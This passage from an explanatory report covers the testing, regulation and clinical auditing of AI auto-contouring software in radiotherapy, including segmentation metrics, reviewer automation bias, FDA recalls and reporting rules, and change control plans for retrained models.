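Almost any acceptance test would pass that mask. Another model might find the tongue but draw the whole outline 0.5 mm too tight, which is less than the width of a voxel. If the tumour is roughly spherical, this second mask holds 56.4 ml and its Dice score is 2 × 56.4 / (60 + 56.4), or 0.969. That is lower than the first mask's score, even though the second mask's error is nearly harmless.

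If the missed tongue of tumour is 8 mm wide and 20 mm long, a surgeon who cuts 5 mm outside the first mask leaves three quarters of it behind. The maximum Hausdorff distance is 20 mm, which clearly reveals the error, but the 95th percentile may not. The tongue makes up about 7% of the tumour's true surface. If the scoring software takes the percentile over the tumour's true surface alone, it reports about 6 mm. If it pools the distances from both outlines, fewer than 5% of them are above zero, so it reports 0. A test plan should state which formula it uses and count missed pieces separately.

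The review *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy* explains that a local segmentation error where the dose changes steeply can greatly alter an organ's estimated dose while barely changing the Dice score.

People reviewing the outlines sometimes disagree with the scores. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software*, assessors rated the outline of a partly collapsed lung a failure despite its good scores, but accepted some bladder and oesophagus outlines with poor scores because missing slices at the end of an organ are easy to add.

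### How much error reviewers leave in

The most direct test of reviewers is *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, from April 2026. Thirteen physicians in Essen corrected target outlines on scans from ten bladder cancer treatment sessions. Each physician saw every case three times, each time starting from a different algorithm's outline without knowing which algorithm had produced it. The researchers examined 13 stretches of outline where two of the algorithms disagreed by more than 5 mm and nearby landmarks showed the true position.

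In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started out worse was still worse after physicians made corrections. On average, 70% of the original error remained. The best physician left 43% of the error, and the weakest removed essentially none of it. Physicians with more than two years' experience did only modestly better than beginners.

Some of the remaining errors affected the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin around the target, 38% of the pieces that the worse algorithm had left out would have received less than 95% of the intended dose. After correction, the figure was still 23%. It fell to 8% with a 7 mm margin, but a wider margin exposes more healthy tissue.

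The researchers chose places where the algorithms disagreed, so 70% is not an average for all outlines. The algorithms also carried an earlier target outline over to a new scan instead of drawing one from scratch. On the rest of the outline, though, correction also removed only about a quarter of the difference between the algorithms. Reviewers should do better with a kidney, which has a clearer edge than a bladder cancer target, but a tumour that spreads into fat is more like the Essen cases.

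*Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* compared editing AI outlines with drawing by hand. Against an expert consensus on 25 patients, the AI's target outlines had a mean Dice score of 0.74. Two experienced oncologists raised this to 0.81 and 0.80 by editing, but had scored 0.85 and 0.83 drawing the target by hand. For the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, their edited outlines matched the consensus about as well as their hand-drawn ones, or better.

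The choice of outline also changed the recorded doses. Under the same beams, 12.9% of the rectum received at least 65 Gy according to the consensus outline, but 20.7% according to one oncologist's edited outline. When the researchers made a new plan for each outline, most differences disappeared. This is weak reassurance if they scored each plan on the outline used to make it, because a plan can score well even when the outline is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the oncologists may have knowingly accepted some outlines as good enough.

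Records from a Beijing hospital suggest that oncologists also tend to follow a model's proposals in routine work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning-based automatic contouring*, ran one model on rectal cancer scans from before and after the hospital introduced it. The model's organ outlines matched the final treatment outlines with a mean Dice score of 0.80 when oncologists had worked without it, and 0.88 when they had edited its proposals. The two periods involved different but similar groups of patients, so the higher score probably reflects the model's influence on the oncologists. A low number of edits is therefore poor evidence that a model is accurate.

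### What FDA clearance discloses

Buyers often have little public information on how a company tested its product. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's public summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023, about three quarters of them in radiology. The summaries omitted the sample size for 53% of devices and the number of test sites for 82%. Only 4.5% of the summaries described the patients' demographics.

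Reporting has improved in some respects. The share of summaries that assessed bias between groups of patients rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19% afterwards. The 2026 summaries for Siemens' and Varian's contouring products also disclose far more than the average summary in the study. Even summaries that give numbers can rest on little data. An older version of AutoContour was validated on 16 magnetic resonance scans, with a mean Dice score of 0.67, according to Innolitics.

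Evidence from patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, only three of which had outcomes such as death or serious illness as their main measure. The count relies on trial links in the FDA's summaries, so it may omit some trials. A trial that measures deaths would in any case be a poor way to test software that outlines kidneys. Studies of dose and of how well staff correct errors would be cheaper and more informative, and companies could do many more of them.

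Recalls are also only a rough measure of safety. Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, three quarters of them for software problems, and 489 adverse-event reports, including 30 injuries and one death. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) studied 950 devices. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, it found that about 6% had been recalled, nearly half of those within a year of clearance. These figures cover everything from heart monitors to whole scanners, so they are not a failure rate for segmentation software.

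Lovell and colleagues searched five years of American adverse-event reports and British safety alerts for problems with contouring software. They found two alerts, both about dose tracking in RayStation rather than its outlines. This is weak evidence that contouring software is safe, because a doctor who fixes a bad outline in half a minute is unlikely to report it.

### The RayStation segmentation recall

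One recall involved automatic segmentation in RayStation, a radiotherapy planning system from RaySearch that can outline organs with deep learning. Users can build new shapes from those outlines, for example by adding a margin, making a wall of a set thickness or subtracting one organ from another. A software bug made these new shapes wrong when the starting outline came from the deep-learning tool.

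According to the FDA's entry, staff judge a plan partly by the dose to each shape, so a wrong shape could lead them to approve an unsuitable plan. The error could make a plan more or less cautious than they intended. The FDA attributed the error to software design.

RaySearch emailed a safety notice to affected customers on 22 January 2021. According to *FDA Device Recall #Z-2039-2023*, the recall covered versions 8B to 10B and five systems. The FDA put it in class II, the middle of its three recall classes (which are separate from device classes), and has since closed it. Judging by the recall number, the FDA apparently did not process the case until 2023, so a hospital that relied on the public database could have learned of the bug two years late.

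This error appeared only after someone added the margin, so a reviewer could have checked the kidney outline on every slice and still missed it. Departments should therefore check both the automatic outlines and the shapes they build from them.

Other recalls involved similar faults in planning software. A fault in Philips' Pinnacle could make a treatment region larger or smaller than intended (Radiology Business, *Hundreds of radiation therapy systems subject to FDA recall*). More recently, RayStation was recalled because it could keep an out-of-date dose calculation after users changed certain outlines (*FDA recall Z-1110-2026*).

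### Complaints, incident reports and corrections

A manufacturer's duties begin with complaints. If a surgeon emails the kidney planner's support desk to say that the mask missed part of a tumour, the email is a complaint even if the surgeon corrected the mask. The company has to record it, decide whether to investigate, and determine whether the law requires a report.

A manufacturer may have to report an error even if it hurt nobody. US law requires reports of malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again, and the MDR requires reports of incidents that might have led to serious harm.

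| Event | Manufacturer's deadline in the US | Manufacturer's deadline in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if the harm was unanticipated |
| Reportable fault that harmed nobody | 30 days | 15 days |
| Urgent danger to the public | 5 working days | 2 days |
| Correction of products already in use | 10 working days after starting, if it reduces a health risk | Before starting, except in an emergency |

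These rules fit broken hardware better than a model that is known to be wrong sometimes. If the manufacturer states in the instructions that the planner outlines 96% of tumours acceptably, one bad mask may not be a malfunction. Ten in a month from one hospital probably indicate a malfunction, perhaps because the hospital has changed its scanner settings. The manufacturer can see this pattern only if it records minor complaints too. The MDR also requires manufacturers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk.

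American hospitals must tell the FDA and the manufacturer about any death linked to a device within 10 working days, and must tell the manufacturer about any serious injury within the same period. They don't have to report malfunctions that harmed nobody, but they should, because otherwise the manufacturer may never hear of them. A useful report includes the software version, the original mask, the corrected mask and the scan settings.

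When a company recalls software, it usually warns users, tells them how to work safely in the meantime and supplies a corrected version. Users rarely send the software back. If the planner shifts masks by one slice on scans with uneven spacing, for example, the company can tell hospitals to stop using it on those scans until they have installed the fix.

### When a retrained model needs new permission

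Updates can be worthwhile. In December 2024 the Beijing hospital replaced its 2018 model with one based on nnU-Net. Wang and colleagues report that outlines outside a statistical control limit became about 81% less common. In a separate test on 21 patients, contouring with the new model took 59% less time than contouring by hand and 22% less than with the old model. Senior oncologists who did not know which model had drawn each outline rated the new model's outlines 4.02 out of 5 on average and the old model's 3.26. These blinded ratings are the best evidence of improvement because nobody had edited the outlines.

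In the United States, a company needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. Under the FDA's guidance on software changes, a fix that only restores the cleared specifications usually has to be documented but doesn't need a new submission. The company may still have to report the fix as a correction.

Retraining the kidney planner's tumour model is different because it changes the masks that surgeons use. Even if the new model is more accurate on average, it may fail on tumours that the old one handled well. Without an authorised change plan, the company should expect to submit a new 510(k). Clearance can be quick. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared version 5 of AutoContour in 30 days.

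A predetermined change control plan lets the company agree a change and its tests with the FDA before making the change. In its guidance on plans for AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. A promise to "improve accuracy using new data" is too vague, because a reviewer could not tell what the company would be allowed to release.

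For the planner, the main terms could be:

| Part of the plan | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Retrain the tumour model on more contrast CT scans of adults, with the same type of network, inputs and outputs |
| Data | Scans from at least three hospitals, labelled under the existing protocol; no patient in both training and test data |
| Test | 200 unseen tumours, each outlined by three radiologists; compare the new model with the cleared one |
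| Accuracy | The 95% confidence interval must rule out a fall of more than 0.01 in mean Dice |
| Serious failures | No more than with the cleared model, overall or in any listed group of patients |
| Release | Test the whole program, give it a new version number, tell users what changed and keep the old version available |

The company could not use this plan to extend the software to children or MR scans, or to add a search for unreported tumours. To change the plan itself, it generally has to submit the change to the FDA.

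### One update of the kidney model

After the planner has been on the market for a year, complaints show that it tends to miss narrow extensions of tumour into the surrounding fat. The company retrains the model with 600 more scans and runs the planned test. The company counts a failure as serious when tumour extends more than 5 mm beyond the mask.

| Tumours | Serious failures, cleared model | Serious failures, retrained model |
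|---|---|---|
| Under 3 cm (40) | 2 | 5 |
| 3 cm or larger (160) | 6 | 2 |
| All (200) | 8 | 7 |

Mean Dice also rises, from 0.88 to 0.90, but the model fails the test because it does worse on small tumours. The three extra failures among 40 could be due to chance, but the company agreed to the limit in advance, so the result still counts as a failure. The company can submit a new 510(k) with its arguments, or retrain the model with more small tumours and test it again.

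If the company keeps testing new models on the same 200 tumours, it will eventually pick one that happens to do well on them. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test cases for each one. If the next model passes on 200 new tumours, it can be released in the United States without a new 510(k), as long as the company has followed the rest of the plan.

The manufacturer should compare every later update with the cleared model, not only with the version before it. Otherwise, small losses could add up. Five updates that each lowered Dice by 0.004 could all pass the test and together lower it by 0.02.

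The FDA's authorisation of the plan has no legal effect in the EU. The planner is in class IIb, and the company has to follow its notified body's procedure for changes. A retrained model that draws different tumour masks is likely to need review before release, so the company should send the notified body the test report, the updated risk analysis and the revised clinical evaluation. For a class III device, the MDR expressly requires approval of changes that could affect safety or performance. Because of the EU review, American surgeons may have the new model months before European surgeons, so anyone who publishes results from the planner should state the version.

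Products still on the EU market under the old directive face a stricter limit. The Medical Device Coordination Group's guidance treats a changed algorithm as a significant change, which ends the product's transitional permission. The maker of such a contouring product can fix minor bugs but generally can't release a retrained model until the product has full MDR certification. The rule stops companies from using updates to avoid the MDR, but it also keeps some hospitals on old models.

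The AI Act is closer to the American approach. A planned change that was part of the first conformity assessment is not a "substantial modification", so it does not trigger a new assessment under that Act, but the company still has to follow the MDR's procedure. The European Commission's December 2025 proposal would add change plans to the MDR. Until it becomes law, the company should ask its notified body how much that body can review in advance.

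### Checks a radiotherapy department can run

A department should test the software on its own patients' scans before using it. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends at least 20 local cases for each clinical protocol, including some with unusual anatomy, metal implants or earlier surgery. For the kidney program, these could include a patient with a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are joined, and a patient with only one kidney.

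Testing 20 cases will reveal a model that is generally poor, but not one that fails occasionally. If all 20 results are acceptable, the true failure rate could be as high as 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). The department should use the results to specify which scans, patients and structures the software may be used for, and to give reviewers a list of the software's common errors.

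Clinicians have to review every outline for every patient. The college advises checking each structure on every slice and in all three planes, starting with the target and the organs closest to it. Checklists and protected time help. Departments should also keep a fully manual process for cases where the software fails, and have staff outline some cases by hand to keep up their skills.

Tracking staff edits to the software's outlines can show problems that nobody notices in a single patient. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) used a script to compare the software's outlines with the approved ones for 1,255 patients at a London NHS trust. Over 18 months, the share of outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%.

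The audit found that the software sometimes outlined only the lower part of the oesophagus, including in five of 11 patients during one two-month period. The trust reported this to the vendor. The audit also found that a vendor update improved one of the heart outlines. Staff made fewer edits in general, but the audit could not establish why. Users said they had standardised their practice and stopped making changes that would not affect treatment, but Mason and colleagues think automation bias probably contributed.

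Staff left 69% of 259 kidney outlines unedited. A department with the same average that outlines 60 kidneys in two months should expect about 41 unedited outlines, and chance variation would usually give between 34 and 49. The real range is somewhat wider because a patient's two kidneys are often both easy or both hard to outline. A lower number may mean that a new scanner setting has made the model less accurate, while a higher one may mean that the model has improved or that staff have stopped checking the outlines. To find out which, the department can have someone outline ten recent cases without seeing the software's proposals.

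The college also recommends keeping a set of local test scans and running the software on them at least once a year and whenever the imaging changes. A retrained model should have a new version number and its own evaluation before clinical use. New computer hardware or a different software library can also change a model's output, so the model should be retested after those changes.

After an update, the department should run the old and new versions on the same scans and look first at the cases where they differ most. It should recalculate the dose for any difference near a target, and check margins and other shapes built from the outlines. This comparison needs the software's original files, because other radiotherapy systems may remove the version information when they save a copy.

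A vendor can change a cloud-based model overnight, so the contract should require notice before each update and let the department stay on the old version until it has finished testing. If the new version fails on the department's own scans, staff should keep using the old one or draw the affected organs by hand, and should send the vendor the failed cases.
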